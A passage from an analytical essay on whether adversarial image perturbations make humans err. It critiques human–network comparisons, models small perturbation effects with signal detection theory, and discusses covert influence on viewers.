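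In a pilot study, five people tried to name such images made from CIFAR-10, with "cannot tell" as an option. They were right on 85% of clean pictures but only 8% of the most heavily changed ones, whose pixel values differed from the originals by about 74 levels on average. They chose "cannot tell" for 83% of these heavily changed pictures. The network gave the original label every time, with almost complete confidence.

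Borji counts the network as correct and calls the difference the human–model gap. But the network is correct only about where the image came from. If the image now shows coloured noise, "cannot tell" is the better description of it, and the network's confidence is the mistake. The gap measures how far people and networks disagree without showing which of them is wrong, so it doesn't give us a better definition of an adversarial example. (With only five people, the pilot also couldn't separate the attack's effect from that of random noise of the same size.)

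A "cannot tell" option is worth adding. The forced-choice experiments in 2018 and 2023 didn't offer one, so participants gave the same answer whether they had a slight preference or a firm belief.

### The objection that people are responding correctly

Even if a picture keeps its category, someone who leans towards the target may not be making a mistake. The argument is:

1. A perturbation towards "dog" adds evidence for "dog" to the picture.
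2. Someone who leans slightly towards "dog" is giving that evidence some weight.
3. It is correct to give evidence weight, so this person is not making a mistake.
4. An adversarial example has to cause a mistake, so the picture is not one for this person.

The first step holds if the perturbation sways people by adding category features, non-robust features, or even an artefact that predicts the category in ordinary photographs. But if the perturbation exploits a flaw people share with machines, the step fails, because the pattern would then be no evidence for "dog".

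The third step confuses giving a false answer with using evidence poorly. A shopkeeper can check a banknote sensibly and still be fooled by a skilful forgery. Likewise, if a photograph shows a cat, "dog" is a false answer even if it was reasonable after a glimpse. The definition concerns false answers, so this counts as a mistake even if the viewer used the evidence well.

The argument would also apply to neural networks. The relabelling experiments indicate that many perturbations contain patterns that predict the target category in ordinary photographs. If responding to these patterns can't be a mistake, a network that calls a perturbed cat a dog may not be making a mistake either, and most standard adversarial examples would no longer count as adversarial.

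Someone defending the objection could reply that networks give the perturbation too much weight. Unlike a sensible viewer, a standard network lets a faint sign of a dog outweigh a plainly visible cat. This difference is real, but the question then becomes how much weight the sign deserves.

In ordinary photographs, the patterns that perturbations add may deserve considerable weight as evidence of category. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, networks that could learn real categories mainly from such patterns classified unaltered photographs correctly 63% to 88% of the time when the targets were random. By comparison, people who match the perturbation on 52% of choices seem to give this evidence too little weight rather than too much.

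However, an attacker changes what the evidence indicates. In the 2018 adversarial condition, every picture perturbed towards "dog" was a photograph of a cat, so someone who knew this and could recognise the perturbation should have taken it as a sign of a cat. People learn to see from scenes that nobody has altered in this way, so leaning towards "dog" could be a good habit in daily life and still lead to errors when someone exploits it.

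### Three tasks with different right answers

The experiments asked different kinds of question, and only some of them had a false answer that a perturbation could cause.

A person who briefly sees a perturbed image of a cat and answers "dog" is wrong, as a viewer with more time can usually confirm. The extra errors in the 2018 study therefore count as mistakes, even if the perturbation worked by hiding the cat's ear, because the definition doesn't specify how an input must cause the mistake. But such a broad definition makes the result less informative, since a well-placed smudge that hid the ear would also meet it.

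People also tended to answer more slowly on adversarial pictures than on clean or flipped ones, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that signs of the true category competed with signs of the target category and made people less confident. The slower answers seem more consistent with weighing mixed evidence than with clearly seeing the target category.

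In the "false" condition, people had to call an airplane a cat or a dog. Both answers were wrong, so the error rate was 100% with or without a perturbation. The perturbation only influenced which wrong answer people gave. This is poor evidence that people were fooled, because they may have known they were looking at an airplane.

When people choose the more cat-like of two omelettes, neither answer is clearly wrong. If the perturbation makes one omelette slightly more cat-like, people who choose it are right, and the other 48% of choices at ε = 2 are mistakes. If it adds nothing cat-like, there may be no right answer. Tramèr and colleagues' hypothetical oracle would put both pictures in the garbage class if the only labels were "cat" and "truck".

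Experiment 4, the best evidence that a perturbation can influence people in a chosen direction, is therefore poor evidence that it makes them err.

### The same sensitivity in an easy and a difficult choice

The tasks also differ in how much other evidence people have, which strongly affects how vulnerable they appear. The signal-and-noise model used earlier, which comes from signal detection theory, shows by how much. Let c be the strength of the evidence against the target category and s the push that the perturbation gives towards it, both in standard deviations of the noise. Then

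P(target) = Φ(s − c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the perturbation shifts the evidence by 0.05 standard deviations. If there is no other evidence (c = 0), choices of the target rise from 50% to 52%. If the picture provides contrary evidence of 2 standard deviations, the person mistakenly chooses the target on 2.3% of trials without the perturbation and only 2.6% with it.

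The table extends the example to an intermediate case, such as a glimpse after which people answer wrongly a quarter of the time, and to larger shifts. A shift of 0.15 corresponds to people's average result in Experiment 4 across all four perturbation sizes, and a shift of 1.05 corresponds to the unseen network's result at ε = 2.

| Evidence against the target | No perturbation | Shift of 0.05 | Shift of 0.15 | Shift of 1.05 |
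|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 50% | 52% | 56% | 85% |
| A glimpse (c = 0.67) | 25% | 27% | 30% | 65% |
| A clear view (c = 2) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 17% |

A small shift in the evidence changes the choice rate by roughly the size of the shift times the height of the bell curve at the point set by the other evidence. That height is 0.399 at the centre, where there is no other evidence, and 0.054 at 2 standard deviations, so the same shift has about seven times as much effect at the centre. A rise from 50% to 52% would reach twice its standard error with about 2,500 answers, while a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% would need about 23,000 answers with the perturbation and another 23,000 without it.

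To say how vulnerable people are, we have to specify the task as well as ε. The first and last rows describe the same sensitivity, but someone who saw only the first might conclude that tiny perturbations can manipulate human vision, while someone who saw only the last might conclude that people are robust.

The calculation assumes that the perturbation has the same strength in every task and simply adds to the other evidence. That may not be true, especially for perturbations that hide things. Under this model, the rise from 8.9% to 13.5% in the untimed cat and dog test corresponds to a shift of about 0.24 standard deviations, but this includes any effect of hiding. The perturbation in that test, at ε = 32, was also much larger than those in Experiment 4.

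### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) offers a useful way to interpret such differences between tasks. Competence is what a system knows or can do internally, and performance is how it behaves under particular conditions. A fluent English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the correct form. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests they expect it to fall.

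Ordinary picture naming may likewise fail to reveal a sensitivity to perturbations that appears when people have to choose between two similar pictures, much as the looking test reveals what babies expect. But unusual conditions can also produce errors that don't reflect what people know. Someone who calls a cat a dog after seeing it for 63 milliseconds still knows what cats look like, and will usually correct the answer after a longer look.

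Firestone argues that fair comparisons of people and machines should account for the limits of both, such as people's imperfect eyesight and a classifier's fixed list of labels. People who have to use a similar list may choose the network's label without believing it is correct, so their agreement is evidence that they rank the labels much as the network does, but not necessarily that they make the same mistake.

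Firestone interprets the 2018 perturbations as adding features that look dog-like to people as well as machines. He credits much of this to the layer that made the networks' input resemble human eyesight. Veerabadran and colleagues later failed to detect a reliable benefit from that layer, which weakens this part of his case. His broader point still holds, because people and networks can behave very differently and still share some sensitivity.

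Despite this distinction, people are still much more robust than standard networks. Standard networks change their answers even when the original object is plainly visible and the correct label is available, while people rarely do so at small ε. Those conditions matter for judging whether an attack will make a person misidentify a cat in good light.

### Influence without a mistake

An attacker might not need anyone to make a mistake. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that even a weak effect on each person could be reliable across a population. They compare their finding with psychological research on priming, in which something people encounter affects their later responses without their recognising the cause. They say their finding differs from most of that work because viewers may dismiss the perturbation as noise, and because an attacker can use networks to design it automatically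 for a chosen effect.

This is a reasonable concern even if every answer is defensible. Someone who notices a flattering caption can allow for its influence, but someone who sees only harmless noise has no reason to. The harm would be that another person had steered their choice without their knowledge, even if they believed nothing false. "Covert influence" would be a clearer term for this than "adversarial error", since an adversarial example, by definition, involves a mistake.

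How much the effect could matter depends on what other evidence people have. If a million people each chose once between two options that seemed equally good to them, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would move about 20,000 of them to the favoured option. If everyone had evidence of 2 standard deviations against that option, the shift would move about 2,800. Both figures assume that the laboratory effect carries over unchanged to a real decision, which no experiment here has tested.

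Elsayed and colleagues suggest that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues are more careful. They say their results suggest that an attack might make the politician look more cat-like or dog-like, but that it remains unknown whether one could change an impression such as trustworthiness. People already influence such impressions with lighting and retouching, so a study of the risk would also need to show that adversarial perturbations add to what those methods can do.
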